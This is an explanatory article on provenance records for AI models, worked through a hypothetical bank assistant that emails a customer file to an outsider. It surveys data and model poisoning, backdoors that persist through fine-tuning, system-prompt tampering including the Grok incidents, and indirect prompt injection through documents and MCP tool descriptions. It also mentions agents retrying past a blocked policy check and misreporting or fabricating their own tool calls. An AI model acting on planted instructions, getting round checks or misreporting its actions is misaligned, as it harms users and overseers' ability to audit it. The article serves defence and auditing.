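# Provenance records for AI models: logging interactions, updates and changes to detect and trace compromise

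## What provenance tracking of a model is and which compromises it is meant to catch

Provenance tracking of an AI model means keeping records of what went into the model, who changed it and when, and what it received and did while it ran. Each provenance record describes where a model, its data or its output came from and what people or software did to it. These records matter for security because a model's weights are typically a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them which training example or which engineer caused a given behaviour, so an operator who suspects interference has to rely on records made earlier.

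The idea began with databases. In 2001 Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan set out two questions that a user may have about a query's answer: why a value appears in it, and where the value came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published *PROV-DM*, a general standard data model for describing the provenance of physical objects, such as cars, as well as files. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed a discipline for investigating failures of AI systems, modelled on the forensics of computers and phones. They wanted findings that a court would accept, which in the United States raises questions about a method's testing, error rate, publication and acceptance among scientists. They sorted the evidence by location: the training process and its data, the underlying hardware and software, the application around the model, and the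 model itself. The paper contains no tools or experiments.

Two years later, Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft extended a system for authenticating publishers' images, video and audio to cover datasets, training software and models, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). They cite the 2001 database paper as an early case for data provenance. Other researchers had already used provenance to defend against tampering with training data, but without cryptographic checks that the data and software were still the originals. Signed records have since come to cover a model's whole lineage, which is the chain of artifacts and operations that produced a version. An artifact is any stored thing with a history, such as a dataset, a weight file or a system prompt.

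### What there is to compromise

A deployed model has weights, which are the numbers set by training. It also has a configuration, which consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), sampling settings, a list of tools and the permissions to use them. In each run it also has a context, which is all the text it reads before answering, including the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and any notes from earlier sessions. Any one of these three can change while the other two stay exactly the same, and different parties often control them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

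A hypothetical bank runs a customer-support assistant built on an open-weight model, meaning the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The bank has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the bank's own examples) through several versions, and runs the current version with a system prompt. The assistant can retrieve documents and send email. On day 40 it emails a customer's file to an outsider, and the bank can't tell from the email which part of the system was at fault.

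A compromise is an unauthorised change to a model or its data, configuration, inputs or access rights, or an unauthorised action by the model itself. The earliest opportunity for an attacker is data poisoning, which means inserting or modifying training examples. NIST reports that poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset can be enough. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change owner and content after the list is published. Attackers can also poison a model later, through fine-tuning examples or the human ratings that some training methods use.

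An attacker may instead replace or edit the weights file directly. NIST calls this model poisoning, and includes the case of a supplier who offers a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can persist through additional safety training and through the customer's fine-tuning. The bank therefore could not assume that several rounds of its own training had removed any backdoor from the model it downloaded. Stokes and colleagues also describe software poisoning, in which clean data passes through altered training code.

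Altering the configuration takes no knowledge of machine learning. Anyone with write access to the stored system prompt can change the assistant's behaviour for every customer at once, then restore the old text an hour later.

A third party can attack an assistant by placing instructions in a document that it retrieves. The language model may treat them as commands because it receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The person using the assistant is often the one harmed. If the assistant has stored memory, an entry from one session can also influence a later one. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on recording what AI agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the provenance of memory must be preserved through writes, updates and retrievals across sessions.

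Theft can leave the model unchanged. If an intruder steals an account, the system accepts the intruder's requests as the owner's. Copying the weights doesn't alter them, so a check of the weight file would find nothing, yet the thief gains inside knowledge that, according to NIST, makes stronger attacks possible. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. If a bank divided its records the same way, one department would keep the account logs and another the model logs, but the investigation of day 40 would require both.

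In the remaining kind of compromise, a model exceeds its authority without any intruder. Agent incidents in 2026 showed that this can happen. Baggili and Behzadan had already named a misspecified training objective as a major cause of AI failures, and NIST relays the advice to design systems as if any model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

### Verifying, detecting and tracing

Operators use provenance records in three ways, and a record that serves one may be useless for another. The first use is verifying that an artifact is still the one somebody approved. This requires comparing it with a reference taken at the time of approval. The bank can check its stored weight file this way on day 40 and learn that nobody has swapped it. The comparison doesn't show whether the approved file was sound, so it will miss a poisoned example that entered before approval.

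Detection means noticing a change or an action that should not have occurred, often without an approved original to compare it with. The bank has no reference copy of future customer messages, for example, so it might look for emails to addresses it has never dealt with, or for a prompt edit without a work order. Such signs are uncertain. Stokes and colleagues point out that statistical detectors of poisoned data produce both false alarms and misses. Their own cryptographic checks avoid nearly all such errors, but only because they test something much narrower, whether the bytes have changed.

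Tracing starts from a known effect and works back to its cause, which requires linked records. Most of the questions that Baggili and Behzadan set for an investigation involve this kind of tracing: what sequence of events led to the failure, where it took place, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. Identifying the data, update, input or actor that caused a behaviour is called attribution. Investigators can also follow the links forward, from a cause to its other effects. Once the bank knows that a document carried hostile instructions, it needs to find every other conversation in which the assistant read that document.

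### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file or record. The widely used SHA-256 function turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a weight file many gigabytes long produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. To verify its weights, the bank computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. Government guidance from May 2025 on securing AI data recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance also advises hashing data and quarantining or discarding whatever fails the comparison.

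That comparison doesn't show how much two files differ. A file resaved in a slightly different format fails it just as a backdoored file does. For large datasets, Stokes and colleagues hash consecutive chunks separately, which also helps locate a mismatch. The result is only as reliable as the reference hash. Stokes and colleagues observe that training data rarely comes with more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an older function for which researchers have long been able to construct two files with the same hash, and an intruder who can replace the file on that site can probably replace the hash too.

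A digital signature deals with the second problem by tying the hash to a key. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. In VAMP, a 2021 Microsoft system, the creator of a dataset signs a manifest, a small file that contains the dataset's hashes and can point to the manifests of its sources. The user checks the signature first and then the hashes.

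All of this assumes, as Stokes and colleagues state, that the computers, the signing infrastructure and the hash functions are secure. Someone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures. If a creator signs a dataset that already contains a poisoned example, the signature covers that example too. Although the paper's title includes the word "Preventing", its conclusion claims only to mitigate one class of data poisoning attacks, where the dataset's publisher can supply a signed manifest. The conclusion does use the word "prevents" for software poisoning, but there too a signature can expose only changes made after the signing.

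An attestation is a signed statement about an event or a state, for example that a given operation produced a given artifact, or that given software is running on given hardware. Suppose the bank's training server signs a statement that code with one hash, run on a dataset with another, produced a weight file with a third. The statement links the three for an investigator, whereas separate signatures would show only that each file is authentic. Records of what agents do are seldom attested. Wang and colleagues grade the protection of such records as logged, tamper-evident (alterations become detectable) or attested. If a record is only logged, its reader has to trust whoever keeps it. The system descriptions they reviewed report no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation, but these were published descriptions of a curated set of systems, and some systems may have protections that their makers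 did not mention.

### The provenance graph and the bank's five candidate causes

A provenance graph links the records. In W3C's vocabulary, it has three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity, such as a training run, occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. In AI, "agent" usually means software that acts through tools, but the W3C term is broader and covers the engineer, the bank and the assistant. Edges have past-tense names, such as *used*, *was generated by*, *was derived from* and *acted on behalf of*. Because an entity has fixed aspects, an edited system prompt counts as a new entity with an edge back to the old one, so the earlier text stays in the history.

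Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the standard to AI agents and demonstrated the extension on a workflow for controlling a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The same pattern fits the bank's case, where the graph starts with the email, an entity, and goes backwards from the harm. A call to the email tool generated the email, and a run of the model led to that call. The run used the system prompt, the message that opened the conversation, the retrieved documents, the customer's file and one particular weight file. A fine-tuning run had generated that weight file from a dataset and the previous version, and the chain continues back to the weights that the bank downloaded. The graph also includes the agents: the model's developer, the engineer who started each fine-tuning run, whoever last edited the prompt, the owner of the account behind the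 conversation, and the assistant, which acted on behalf of the bank.

Each candidate cause has its own place in this graph.

| Candidate cause | Part at fault | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training example | Weights, by way of the data | An entity that a fine-tuning run used |
| Swapped weights | Weights | A weight file that no recorded training run generated |
| Altered system prompt | Configuration | A new version of the prompt, with an edge to whoever edited it |
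| Retrieved document carrying instructions | Context | An entity that the model run on day 40 used |
| Stolen account | Access rights | A wrong name on the agent behind a request or an edit |

The graph alone does not show which inputs affected the outcome. If the assistant read six documents before it sent the email, the graph has six *used* edges, even though at most a few of the documents made any difference. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about AI agents. A log can show that a step took place, but it cannot show that the outcome would have been different without it. An investigator therefore has to infer dependence, for instance by replay, which means running the model again with one of the recorded inputs removed and seeing what changes.

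A provenance record that identifies a model only by its name and settings can miss swapped weights. Souza and colleagues' software records the model's provider, name and settings, which suits a cloud-hosted model. If the bank recorded only those details, a different weight file under the old name would produce an identical entry. To tell the two files apart, the record would need to include a hash of the file.

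If someone makes a request from a stolen account, the provenance record will be wrong. The bank's graph would name the account's owner as the person who made the request, and the AI model's own records might not contradict it. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the W3C provenance model, provenance in this form is somebody's description of what happened, and two conflicting descriptions can both be valid.

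The five candidates can also combine, as when an intruder uses an engineer's stolen account to alter the prompt. They don't cover the case in which nobody interfered and the assistant sent the file on its own. The bank could reach that conclusion mostly by ruling out the other five.

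## What to record about each interaction

The bank can rule out a cause only if it kept a record that would have shown signs of that cause. For a single run of the assistant, that record is a trace, which lists the inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs in order. The entry below is complete and covers the run on day 40, in which the customer wrote "Please send my loan papers to my adviser" without giving an address. All values are fictional, and the hashes are shortened.

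| Field | Entry for day 40 | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Request at 14:02:11, email at 14:02:39 | In what order did things happen? |
| Session | Conversation 5521, second message | Could an earlier message have influenced this run? |
| User | Account 208, password login, new device | Who made the request? |
| Agent | Support assistant, software release 2.3, server 3 | Which program acted, and on which machine? |
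| Delegated authority | For account 208 under support policy 12: read that customer's file, send email | On whose behalf did the assistant act, and within what limits? |
| Model | Version 4, weight file hash 7be1… | Was this the approved model? |
| Configuration | System prompt revision 19, hash c03a…; tool list revision 8 | Had anybody changed the instructions or the tools? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, seed 8841 | Can the bank repeat the run? |
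| Context | System prompt, tool descriptions, the conversation so far, three passages from two documents, the loan file; full text, with the source and hash of each part | What did the model read, and where did it come from? |
| Tool calls | Search documents; read loan file; send email with the file to one outside address; all arguments and results | What did the assistant do? |
| Permission decisions | Email allowed automatically under rule 7; no human approval requested | Who or what let the email go? |
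| Output | "I have sent your loan papers to your adviser." | What did the customer see? |
| Recorded reasoning | "The customer wants the adviser to have the file." | What reason did the assistant give? |

The time, session, user and agent fields let the bank match this entry with records from its other systems. If an intruder altered the system prompt and restored it an hour later, the bank can compare the time of the run with the prompt's edit history to determine which version was in use. The user field alone doesn't show whether an account was stolen. The login details recorded with it can give reason for suspicion, but an unfamiliar device may just be the user's new phone.

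Delegated authority is the permission that a person or organisation passes to the agent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record, which has a field for this permission. In the paper's worked example, where an agent investigates a database failure, the field names the on-call team that delegated the task, the access policy behind the agent's role, and the permitted scope, which was reading monitoring data for the payments service. It also contains the whole chain of authority, from an automatic trigger to the team to the agent. If the bank's assistant had opened another customer's file, a field like this would show that it had exceeded its authority, whatever the cause.

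OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names from an open-source monitoring project, has one field for the model that the software requested, such as "gpt-4", and another for the model that responded, such as the more exact "gpt-4-0613". Both fields contain only names, so the bank also records the hash of the weight file. If the model server computed that hash from the file it had loaded, a match with the approved version rules out swapped weights for this run. If the model was trained on a poisoned example, the entry can only identify the version whose training records the bank has to search.

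Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. The bank needs them to replay an interaction, although OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed (the starting number for the random choices) as only "more likely" to return the same result.

### What the model read

The bank's support library might hold 40,000 documents. Recording which passages entered the assistant's context would leave investigators with two documents to check, rather than all 40,000 if the record showed only that the assistant had access to the library. Vispute and Kadam call their rule "retrieval provenance over availability provenance". Their example entry contains the search query, the identifiers of three retrieved passages, and the total length of 2,840 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Repeating the search later may not recover the same passages, because staff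 add and edit documents, and the same query on day 45 may return different results.

In the day 40 case, the customer gave no address, so the outsider's address must have come from somewhere else. The bank can search the recorded context for it. If the address is in a retrieved passage, the bank should suspect that document first. If it's in the system prompt, the bank should find out who last edited the prompt. If it's in the customer's own file, under "adviser", the bank should find out who entered it and whether they were using a stolen account. If it's nowhere in the context, that suggests a problem with the weights, or something that happened after the model produced its output. None of these findings is proof, but the bank needs the full context to distinguish between these possibilities.

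A model may not receive everything that was retrieved for it. Agent software may fetch ten passages and drop seven to save space. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the data source, the documents that a search returned, and the messages sent to the model, and only the messages show what the model received. For each returned document, it recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score. Neither would change if somebody edited the document on day 39 and changed it back on day 41, so the bank's entry includes the text and a hash of each part.

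In practice, the text may be missing altogether. The OpenTelemetry library for recording calls to OpenAI's models captures prompts and responses only if the operator turns this on, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry also allows software to filter or truncate messages, and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Privacy is a good reason to leave capture off, but a bank that did so would have no way to look for the address, even though it would know when its assistant ran and how many tokens it used.

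Tool descriptions also belong in the context field. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a separate program, the MCP server, offers tools to the model and describes what they do. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that an attacker who controls a server can put instructions in these descriptions, even after users have come to trust an earlier version. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the optional parts of tool definitions by default because they can be large. If those parts include the description, following this advice would leave investigators without some of the text the model read.

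### Actions, permissions and reasons

A system can log every tool call and still record too little about each one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage and detail separately. Action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. Suppose the bank logged all three tool calls on day 40 but kept only three of the six required fields for each (the tool's name, the time and the result). Coverage would be 100% and fidelity 50%, and the missing fields could include the email's recipient.

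In their running example, which is similar to the bank's case, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses information it shouldn't. The log includes the database query and the email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with changed content, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't distinguish an ordinary approved message from an attempt to get around the check. The bank should therefore record blocked attempts, retries and approvals as separate events.

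Missing information in a log is also ambiguous. If the entry for day 40 had no approval field, nobody may have approved the email, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, though they regard the problem as open. The simplest solution is to record the absence explicitly, as in the bank's entry, which includes a note that the software requested no approval.

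Nian and colleagues also give a short proposition about missing fields. If software can check a rule, but a field needed for the check is absent from every step that could help decide it, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". For example, the bank may have a rule that no customer file goes to an outside address without human approval. Checking it requires a record of the recipient, the type of data in the attachment, and the approval. If the software never records approvals, the rule is undecidable for every email the assistant has sent, however many events are in the log. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, and it applies only to mechanical rules. They leave rules that need judgement, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", as an unsolved problem.

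The last field, recorded reasoning, is the distinctive part of the Agent Execution Record. For each step, the agent writes down its intent, what it concluded from the tool's result, and how that conclusion changes its plan. Vispute and Kadam argue that investigators cannot reliably reconstruct this reasoning later from a log of calls. In their example, two agents make identical calls to check a database component, one because it is working through every layer in order and the other because an error code pointed to that component.

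However, the agent writes the reasons itself and may make up a plausible story after the choice. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this, as well as the risk that annotations will be fluent but empty. They compare the fields to doctors' case notes, which are self-reported but still useful. For the bank, this means recording the assistant's stated reason as the assistant's claim, separately from the events that other software observed.

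### Five published schemas

A schema is an agreed list of fields with rules for filling them in. No published schema covers the whole entry for day 40, partly because designers built the schemas for different purposes.

PROV-AGENT, the extension of the W3C standard described earlier, is the best of them at recording how events are linked. Souza and colleagues represent each tool execution as an activity, connect it to the model calls that informed it, and connect each model call to its prompt, model and response. They also store which machine and processor ran each task. In their 3D-printing workflow, the decision about one layer feeds into the decision about the next, so a single error can spread, and a researcher can query the graph for the later outputs it affected. The first version of the software records only an identifier and a name for the agent itself, although the design has room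 for more.

*Auditable Agents* gives tests for records but doesn't define a file format. To reach a defensible verdict, an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Nian and colleagues turn these five questions into an "Auditability Card" that an agent's makers would publish, and add a sixth about what happens when logs are missing.

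*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a tamper-evident ledger of events in a model's life. It links technical events, such as training runs, evaluations and deployments, with approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. The bank could use it to find out who approved version 4, but not what version 4 did at 14:02. According to Nian and colleagues, the ledger's event types include the start of a fine-tuning run and the completion of a deployment, but no tool calls or retries.

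OpenTelemetry has the widest coverage of ordinary technical fields, and its field names aren't tied to any one vendor. It has no field for delegated authority, permission decisions or human approval. It's also unfinished, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (a span is the record of one operation) has the status "Development". The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August there was still no official release, as Boyu Wang (2026) reports for the software vendor TrueFoundry.

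| Schema | Most useful for day 40 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues) | Following links from the email back to prompts and data | Little about the agent's identity and version in the first software |
| Agent Execution Record (Vispute and Kadam) | Delegated authority, retrieved passages, stated reasons | The example entry has a model name but no hash or sampling settings |
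| *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) | Testing whether the record can settle a policy question | Conditions for a record, without a standard format |
| Audit trails (Ojewale and colleagues) | Who approved the model and its deployment | No tool calls or retries |
| OpenTelemetry | Model, settings, context and tool calls | No authority or permission fields; still in development |

The bank would do best to combine OpenTelemetry's names for the common fields, its own fields for authority and permissions, W3C-style links, and a separate ledger of approvals. This recommendation is based on what each schema contains, because tests of how well the schemas support an investigation are lacking. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten benchmarks for AI agent security, none of which checks whether an audit schema is complete or tracks whether actions carry a verifiable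 source.

### Where to capture the events

A field is only as reliable as its capture point, the place where software filled it in. The bank can choose from five capture points: the assistant's own account, the agent software around it, the model server, the operating system and the network.

The assistant's stated reasons appear only in its own account, which can be wrong about plain facts. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent in their deployment that reported searching the Montreal region when its call had named Ashburn.

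Agent software is the ordinary program that assembles the context and carries out tool calls, so it can record the source of each piece of text. Souza and colleagues capture events in this software. A developer adds one line of code above each tool function to save its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model saves prompts and responses. If the developer omits that line, the tool leaves no such entry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* likewise define what the calling program records about a model call. That program may be unable to identify exactly what answered, and OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named in the record may differ from the actual provider.

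A model server receives the exact text and settings and has loaded the weight file, so it is the natural place to record the file's hash. But the text arrives already assembled, so the server may have no reliable way to distinguish the customer's sentences from those in a document. It also produces the request to send an email but has no information about whether one was sent. The bank runs its own server because its model is open-weight, but a company that rents a model from a cloud provider would have to rely on the provider for these records.

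The operating system can record which programs ran and which files changed, and the network can record which outside machines the bank's computers contacted. Neither record includes the reasons for these actions, and encryption often hides the content of network traffic. But both may show effects that the agent software never handled. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that silently sent attackers a blind copy of every email. The agent's record of such an email would accurately show one recipient and a successful result. An investigator would need the mail system's own delivery log to find the second recipient. On day 40, the bank should compare that log with the arguments of the assistant's call to establish whether the model supplied the outsider's address or the email tool added it.

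### Checking the assistant's account against independent logs

Vispute and Kadam propose to collect the agent's account and independent records of the same run, and then compare them. Three interceptors supply the independent records:

- A wrapper around each MCP server logs every request from the agent and every response.
- A trap in the command shell logs each command before it runs.
- A background process watches the agent's working directories and logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

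The interceptors write to a directory that the agent can read but not modify. After the session, a separate program called the reconciler matches the agent's reported steps with the logs. It counts logged calls that the agent didn't report as hidden actions, and reported calls that no interceptor logged as fabricated ones. For each matched pair, it compares the tool names and parameters, a check that would catch the Montreal error. The reconciler also produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on coverage of MCP calls, coverage of shell commands, the rate of matching tool names, the fabrication rate and the rate of hidden calls.

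Suppose the interceptors logged four tool calls on day 40 and the assistant reported three of them correctly. The bank would know that a fourth call took place and have its arguments, but would not know why the assistant made it. The wrapper also sits between the agent and the tool, so it cannot record what the tool does after receiving a call. With a server like the unofficial Postmark one, both records would show a single recipient and the reconciler would find no mismatch.

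Nobody has published how often the two accounts agree in practice. Vispute and Kadam plan an evaluation of the scores but report no results. They also assert that the agent cannot disable the shell trap, but they don't describe a test of this.

Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program some of them built that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and records the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so customers would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen by its developers, and gave false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These figures come from the developers, and the researchers call for independent replication. Aegis records the immediate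 caller more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind the call.

As evidence of poor records in the field, *Auditable Agents* reports 617 security findings, such as tools that accept unchecked input, from a scan of six open-source agent projects. It treats these findings only as an indirect sign of how well the projects could support an audit.

If the logs are gone, very little can replace them. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. It assigned 82 to 87% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a harsher test that removed all agent identities, the figure for attributing text to agents fell to between 21 and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tested. The method wouldn't help the bank, which has a single assistant and already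 knows who wrote the email, and it cannot restore the arguments of a tool call or an approval that no software recorded.

### Who has to set this up

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine afterwards whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions both while it runs and after an incident. The agent's developer and its deployer, the organisation that puts it into service, share this work.

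Developers have to build the agent to log its inputs, its tool calls with their parameters and results, its outputs, and its reasoning, including plans it considered and rejected. They should also let users see what the agent did on their behalf. On day 40, a list of actions in the customer's account might have exposed the email within minutes. Deployers adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs from alteration, and set up alerts so that somebody acts on the logs.

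If the bank, as a deployer, bought the agent software from a vendor, its choices depend on the vendor's. It can switch on content capture and decide who may read the logs. It can't recover permission decisions that the software never recorded, so it needs to check the software against the list of fields before signing the contract. When agents from different organisations work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them is best placed to keep their records consistent, for instance by giving each task one identifier that every agent's log repeats.

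## What to record about each change to a model

The trace from day 40 identifies version 4 of the model and revision 19 of the system prompt, but it doesn't show how the bank made either of them. To find that out, investigators need a record of each change, written at the time. In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025), a security adviser at Google, writes that the record should at minimum show where an artifact came from, who made or changed it, which datasets it was trained on, and what source code produced it. He recommends capturing this information while the artifact is being made. He points out that AI training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, so an engineer who writes them down a month later is relying on memory.

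### From the dataset to the release

The table below follows a model from its data to its release. It combines published guidance with items that the bank's case calls for.

| Step | What to record | Use in the bank's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Source, date and hash of each file; who added it | Finding who supplied a suspicious example |
| Filtering | Filter code and settings; hashes before and after | Checking whether somebody weakened the filter |
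| Base model | Publisher, exact version, hash, signature | Finding other users of the same download |
| Training code and settings | Hashes of code and libraries; learning rate, random seed, order of the data | Ruling out altered code |
| Checkpoints | Hash of each, the previous checkpoint, the data used since | Narrowing down when a behaviour began |
| Fine-tuning | Parent model, dataset, settings, who started the run | Linking version 4 to version 3 |
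| Merging | All parent models, method, proportions | Searching every parent's history |
| Quantisation | Hashes of the original and the result, method, precision | Explaining why two files differ |
| Adapters | Hashes of the adapter and its base model | Finding an addition to approved weights |
| System prompt | Full text, hash, editor, reviewer, time live on each server | Confirming or ruling out an altered prompt |
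| Safety filters | Version, thresholds, whether on or off | Explaining why nothing stopped the email |
| Routing | Rules, and which model version serves which requests | Confirming which version answered |
| Approval | Who approved which hashes, on what test results | Finding changes that nobody approved |
| Release and rollback | Everything live at once, start and end times, reason | Reconstructing the system as it was on day 40 |

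A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved part-way through training. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Safety filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs, and routing rules determine which model answers a request.

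C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* gives a simple way to link these steps. C2PA, a coalition that began by attaching signed histories to photographs and video, treats everything that went into a file as an ingredient. The ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and those of a checkpoint are the previous checkpoint and the training data. C2PA also warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided up or the order in which the model receives it. The table includes the order because hashes of the individual files would still match after such a change.

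Adapters are awkward to represent because they don't work alone. Under C2PA's guidance, a record can list the adapter as a fine-tuned model, but then the reader has to know that it needs the base model to run. Or it can list the base model and the adapter as two models working together, which is more explicit but repeats information. Version 2.2 of the guidance leaves open how to represent such combinations in general, and it doesn't cover merging. The practical risk is that somebody could attach an adapter to an approved model without changing the hash of the main weight file, so a bank that allowed adapters would need to include their hashes in every trace.

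Quantisation causes the opposite problem by making a harmless change look like an attack. If the bank tested version 4 at 16 bits per weight and later served a 4-bit copy, the two files would have unrelated hashes. Without a record linking the files, an investigator couldn't tell the copy from a swapped model. The bank should also test the copy, since rounding the weights can change some answers.

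If the bank rolls back from version 5 to version 4, it should record the rollback as a new release of version 4 and keep the entries for version 5. Otherwise nobody will be able to explain the emails that version 5 sent. Rolling back the weights also leaves the newer prompt and filters in place unless somebody reverts them too, and the bank may never have tested the old weights with them.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

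One new sentence in a system prompt can alter a model's answers to every user while each weight file still matches its approved hash. This happened in May 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to users on X, when it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects.

xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, attributed this to "an unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, somebody had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't edit a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

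Of the items in the table, the statement gives which part of the system changed, roughly when, and which control failed. It leaves out the text of the change, who made it, how that person got past the review, and how long the new prompt was live. The time is also ambiguous, because xAI gave it as about 3:15 AM PST, but California was on daylight time in May. The change therefore happened at about either 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. Being unsure of the time by an hour would matter to the bank if an intruder had altered its prompt only briefly.

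Grok posted a reply blaming "some rogue employee". The reply is no evidence of who edited the prompt, because a language model generated it and may have been restating the company's post. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February, when the chatbot briefly censored some sources.

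In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, this time for a different reason. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" on 7 July had unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update, which xAI did not call unauthorised, was live for 16 hours. xAI staff found the responsible lines by ablation (removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results). One line described Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

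By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but the software developer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI updated that history by hand. Willison recommended that the company publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

The bank could have the same gap. If its record of the system prompt is a file that engineers edit, and other software adds text to the prompt afterwards, even a complete history of the file may not show the cause. The bank should have the model server hash the final prompt it receives and record the result. If revision 19 has the hash c03a… in the edit history and the server recorded the same hash on day 40, the assistant ran with the recorded text. A different hash would mean that a person or program had changed the prompt without leaving an entry in the history.

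### What a signature on a model covers

The files that make up the model itself can now be signed in a common format, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. The list can include weights, configuration files, datasets, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is a separate file, so the model's own format doesn't have to change.

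Signing the files together prevents a mix-up that separate signatures would allow, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, each validly signed. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives this reason among others, and distinguishes three types of claim that a signer can make:

- An integrity claim ties a model to a hash.
- A provenance claim states the process and inputs that produced the model.
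- A property claim states something about the model, such as its score on a test.

Each claim identifies who made it, and the user must decide whether to trust them. The coalition, whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It also asks for a new signature after every fine-tuning or quantisation. Users should verify a model when they download it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

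A model can be harmful even if all its signatures are valid. Suppose the bank followed all this advice, and on day 40 it finds that version 4's signature is valid and every hash matches. Unless someone stole the signing key, nobody has swapped the weights since the bank signed them. But suppose a contractor had put a poisoned conversation into the training data for version 3, and the harmful behaviour remained after the bank fine-tuned version 3 into version 4. The bank signed the poisoned dataset and both versions itself, so every signature would still be valid. A signed claim that version 4 passed 2,000 test conversations could also be true, if none of them contained the phrase that triggers the behaviour.

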